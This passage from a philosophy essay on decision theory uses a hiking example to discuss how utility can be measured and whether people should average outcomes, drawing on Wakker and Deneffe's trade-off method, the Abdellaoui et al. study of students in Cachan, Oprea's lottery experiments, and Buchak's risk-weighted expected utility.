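Staying home on Saturday rates 6.1. With a 70% chance of dry weather, averaging with the ordinary probabilities gives the hike 7, so she should go. But her own weights give the hike 5.3, so she will feel inclined to stay home. The weights explain that inclination, but they don't show that she should follow it.

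The close agreement could also be a coincidence, since she may not share the students' average weights. She can test this by asking herself what chance of a dry hike would be as good as a 50% chance of a day at home, with a wet hike otherwise in both cases. If she averages utilities and home is at 8, her answer should be 40%. If she uses the students' weights and home is at 6.1, it should be about 19%. An answer of 35%, as in the earlier example of an inconsistent scale, would fit the curve better than it would fit the students' weights.

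### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way of measuring utility that works whatever weights a person uses. They called it the trade-off method. In a version with French francs, it goes as follows:

1. Offer a one-third chance of FF 5,000, with FF 2,000 otherwise.
2. Find the sum t₁ that makes this exactly as good as a one-third chance of t₁, with FF 1,000 otherwise.
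3. Replace FF 5,000 with t₁ and find the next sum, t₂, in the same way. Repeat as often as needed.

Let w be the weight the person gives a one-third chance. The first indifference means that

w × [u(t₁) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)]

The second equation has the same right-hand side, with u(t₂) − u(t₁) in the brackets on the left. The two steps in utility must therefore be equal, even if w is unknown. Each step up is just large enough to make up for the same loss of FF 1,000 on the other side of the gamble.

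This gives a series of equal steps, much like the copies of a small difference in liking that the walker could lay end to end. But this series relies on choices, so a researcher can compare its steps with those a person finds by introspection.

### Comparing choices with introspection

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) made this comparison in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*. They interviewed 50 economics students in Cachan, near Paris, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. Each student first went through six steps of the trade-off method. The researchers then asked for a sum s₂ that the student preferred to t₁ as strongly as they preferred t₁ to FF 5,000, and continued upwards in the same way. These questions involved no risk and no choice.

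The average sums, in francs, were:

| Step | From choices between gambles | From strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows match by design. None of the later differences was statistically significant.

These results also help answer the objection Piper raised against Allais in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that people asked about the strength of their preferences may only be comparing sums of money. The sixth sum would have been about 23,300 francs if the students had made every gap the same number of francs, and about 87,000 if they had kept the ratio between sums the same. Their average of 30,161 suggests they weren't simply doing either.

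The researchers worried that students might have used the same rule of thumb in both tasks, so they asked 34 of them what certain sum was as good as a gamble between FF 5,000 and the student's own top sum. When the chance of the top sum was two-thirds, the average answer was FF 13,329. Under expected utility, this should be two-thirds of the way up the utility scale, but the trade-off method put that point at about FF 18,000. If a two-thirds chance instead has a weight of 0.51, FF 13,329 should be just over halfway up, and the trade-off method put the halfway point at FF 14,244. When the chance was one-third, which has a weight of about one-third, the answers agreed with the trade-off method without any correction.

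The measure that disagreed with introspection also disagreed with the students' other choices, and the same correction removed both disagreements. This is good evidence that an indifference at 80% can greatly overstate how much someone likes a day at home.

This result is weaker evidence that the two scales are identical. Failing to find a significant difference among 47 people doesn't show that there is none, and the sums from strength of preference were higher at every step after the first. If that difference is real, the students' felt value levelled off slightly faster than their utility, which is the opposite of relative risk aversion. The choices were also hypothetical, since the researchers couldn't pay out such large sums, and the analysis gave every student the same weights. Tests on individual students gave no significant results, so the agreement holds only for averages.

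All the sums were gains between about $850 and $5,000, so nobody compared a good day with a bad one, which the walker has to do. But Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder that found similar agreement for health, using the percentage of time a person suffers from migraine.

### Later tests

*Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) used five methods of measuring utility and found clear violations of expected utility. Prospect theory improved on expected utility mainly when one option was certain, and did no better when both were risky.

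In 2013 Abdellaoui, Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues compared utility under risk with utility over time, which they inferred from choices between earlier and later payments. The two were uncorrelated, and utility under risk was more curved. Neither measure was introspective, so this doesn't contradict the Cachan result, but it does make it less likely that one scale of value underlies all of a person's choices.

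In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether probability weighting has anything to do with risk. He asked participants to value lotteries, which paid the contents of one box drawn at random from 100, and riskless "mirrors", which paid the average of all 100 boxes. People made much the same errors in both, undervaluing sets in which most boxes contained money and overvaluing those in which few did. This suggests that the weights reflect difficulty in combining many numbers. Daniel Banki and colleagues replied in 2025 that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that those who passed all the comprehension checks showed the usual pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors.

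The walker's reluctance at 70% is probably a mistake in arithmetic if Oprea is right, but if his critics are right, it may be a real attitude to risk, and she has to decide whether to accept it.

### Averaging liking or averaging utility

Mongin and Baccelli describe a wide range of views on whether expected utility captures the essentials of rational agency. Under Pollock's original rule, the walker averages her liking. On this view, giving the wet hike a probability of 0.3 already accounts for the risk of rain, and any further caution counts it twice. If she would spend the morning worrying about the sky, she can include that too. If the worry took 1.2 points off the hike whatever the weather, the hike's average would fall to 5.8 and she should stay at home. But she shouldn't subtract anything for a risk that doesn't affect how she feels.

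A standard decision theorist would tell her to average utilities and ignore the gaps she feels. But if her answer of 80% came from decision weights, a utility of 8 for a day at home doesn't represent her own preferences. Suppose she can have either a 50% chance of a day at home or a 30% chance of a dry hike, with a wet hike otherwise in both cases. Averaging utilities gives 4 and 3, which favours the first. If she values home at 6.1 and weights the chances as the students did, she would value the options at about 2.6 and 3.2 and prefer the second. The theorist's advice requires a utility scale that fits her choices in general, and there may not be one.

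John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) offers a different reason for trusting gambles. Broome discusses what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more good on average. He named it after Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that gambles be ranked by the average value of the money instead of the average sum. Broome suggests that amounts of good may get their meaning from how we weigh one good against another, including across uncertain outcomes. On this view, if an 80% chance of a dry hike is exactly as good for the walker as a day at home, then home is 80% of the way up the scale of goodness, and it makes no sense to say that home is really at 6 and she is being cautious.

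This is attractive when we have no other way to judge the amounts, as when someone weighs a friendship against a career. It is less convincing for a day at home if she can already compare the differences in how much she likes the outcomes. She could accept that a day at home scores 6 for liking and 8 for goodness, but then she has to explain what makes it better than her liking suggests. She would also need coherent judgements about which prospects are better. A preference that results from misjudging an 80% chance isn't evidence of how good anything is.

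### Wedgwood's alternative

Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise expected goodness, and that preferences can't serve the purpose decision theorists use them for. He considers two possible meanings of "preferring" besides liking.

It might mean making a conditional choice: if a person is to count either of two options as eligible, she will count the first and not the second. He takes an example from Broome of someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the church, neither of which is better than the other. With only these two options, she could reasonably choose either. If the army then offers a second post that pays $500 more but is otherwise identical, she should rule out the original post but not the church. The church now ranks above the original army post although neither has changed, so a single utility for each career can't represent her choices.

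Preferring might instead mean judging that one option is better. Suppose someone is 51% confident that A is better than B, but only by 1 unit, and 49% confident that B is better by 100. She should choose B even though she thinks A is probably better, because her choice should depend on how much better each option might be and how probable that is. Wedgwood concludes that once we include her expectation of goodness, we don't need to add preference or utility.

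His argument works well against a theory that starts from bare preferences. It is less useful for deciding whether home is at 6 or 8, because he concedes that for any ordinary kind of good, a person may rationally take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, even though the gamble is worth 100.5 on average. He therefore introduces a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", designed so that a rational agent maximises its expected value. If liking is an ordinary good, the walker may rationally be cautious about it. She would then have to know how much caution is reasonable before she could find out how choiceworthy a day at home is.

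### May the spread of outcomes count?

Allais thought that people have a cardinal scale of value and may still reasonably care how the values of a gamble's outcomes are spread. Lara Buchak develops a similar view in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a plan with two outcomes is worth

L(worse) + r(p) × [L(better) − L(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome, and r represents how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst. One of her examples is r(p) = p². The hike with a 70% chance of dry weather is then worth 0.49 × 10 = 4.9, so someone with home at 6 should stay there. She should go only when the chance is above about 77%, close to the walker's 80%.

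This has the same form as probability weighting but a different meaning. Buchak's agent believes the chance is 70% and treats it as 70% when she forms other beliefs, but she cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than about an equal improvement to a good one. Tversky and Kahneman's weights are harder to defend in this way, because they make people reckless about small chances. Someone with those weights would give up a day she liked at 1.5 for a 10% chance of a dry hike, which is worth only 1 on average.

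Critics object that such an agent can't always stick to her plans. In the Allais lottery, someone who has chosen gamble 4 may learn that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. She may then wish she had chosen gamble 3, which would now pay $500,000 for certain. Buchak's agent can foresee this and resolve to keep to her choice, but she needs a reason to follow a plan she no longer prefers.

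### Choices made once

The long-run argument for averaging doesn't seem to apply to a single Saturday. If the walker rates staying home at 6 and the chance of dry weather is 70%, she has a 30% chance of regretting the hike. If she faced the same choice on 100 Saturdays with independent weather, she would total about 700 by always hiking and 600 by always staying home. The chance that always hiking would leave her with less than 600 is just over 1%.

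This is a serious problem for the constant curve that turned 6 into 8. If she applies it to her total liking, each hike is only as good as a guaranteed 4.8, however many hikes there are, so she would turn down all 100. Turning down a hike on one Saturday seems merely careful, but turning down all 100 over two years seems unreasonable, since together they have about a 98% chance of giving her more than staying at home.

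Buchak's rule avoids this result. With r(p) = p², a plan is worth the average of the worse of two independent tries. One hike is worth 4.9, but 100 hikes are worth about 674, more than the 600 for 100 days at home. The walker then has to decide whether to judge this Saturday alone or as part of her life. Pollock's theory supports the second, since it evaluates scenarios by their total liking to the end of the agent's life. If she expects 99 other hikes like this one, this one raises their combined value by about 6.9, more than the 6 she would get from a day at home. So she should go, even if she is as cautious as before.

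The long-run argument therefore helps with a one-time choice, as long as the choice is small compared with the other risks in the agent's life and mostly independent of them. Those other risks don't have to involve hiking.

The long-run argument doesn't help with a choice whose stakes far exceed the rest. Suppose an operation offers a patient a 70% chance of ten years at a liking of 10 and a 30% chance of ten years at 0, while without it she would have ten years at 6. The operation averages 70 point-years against 60, but there will be no later operations to make up for a bad result. If she weights the chance of the better outcome by r(p) = p², the operation is worth only 49. She could decline without being mistaken about the probabilities or her likings, so we can fault her choice by Pollock's rule only if something other than the long run requires her to average.

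She has to decide how much the spread matters only if the chance of success is between 60% and about 77%. Outside that range, both rules give the same answer. She should decline at 50%, for example, and accept at 85%.
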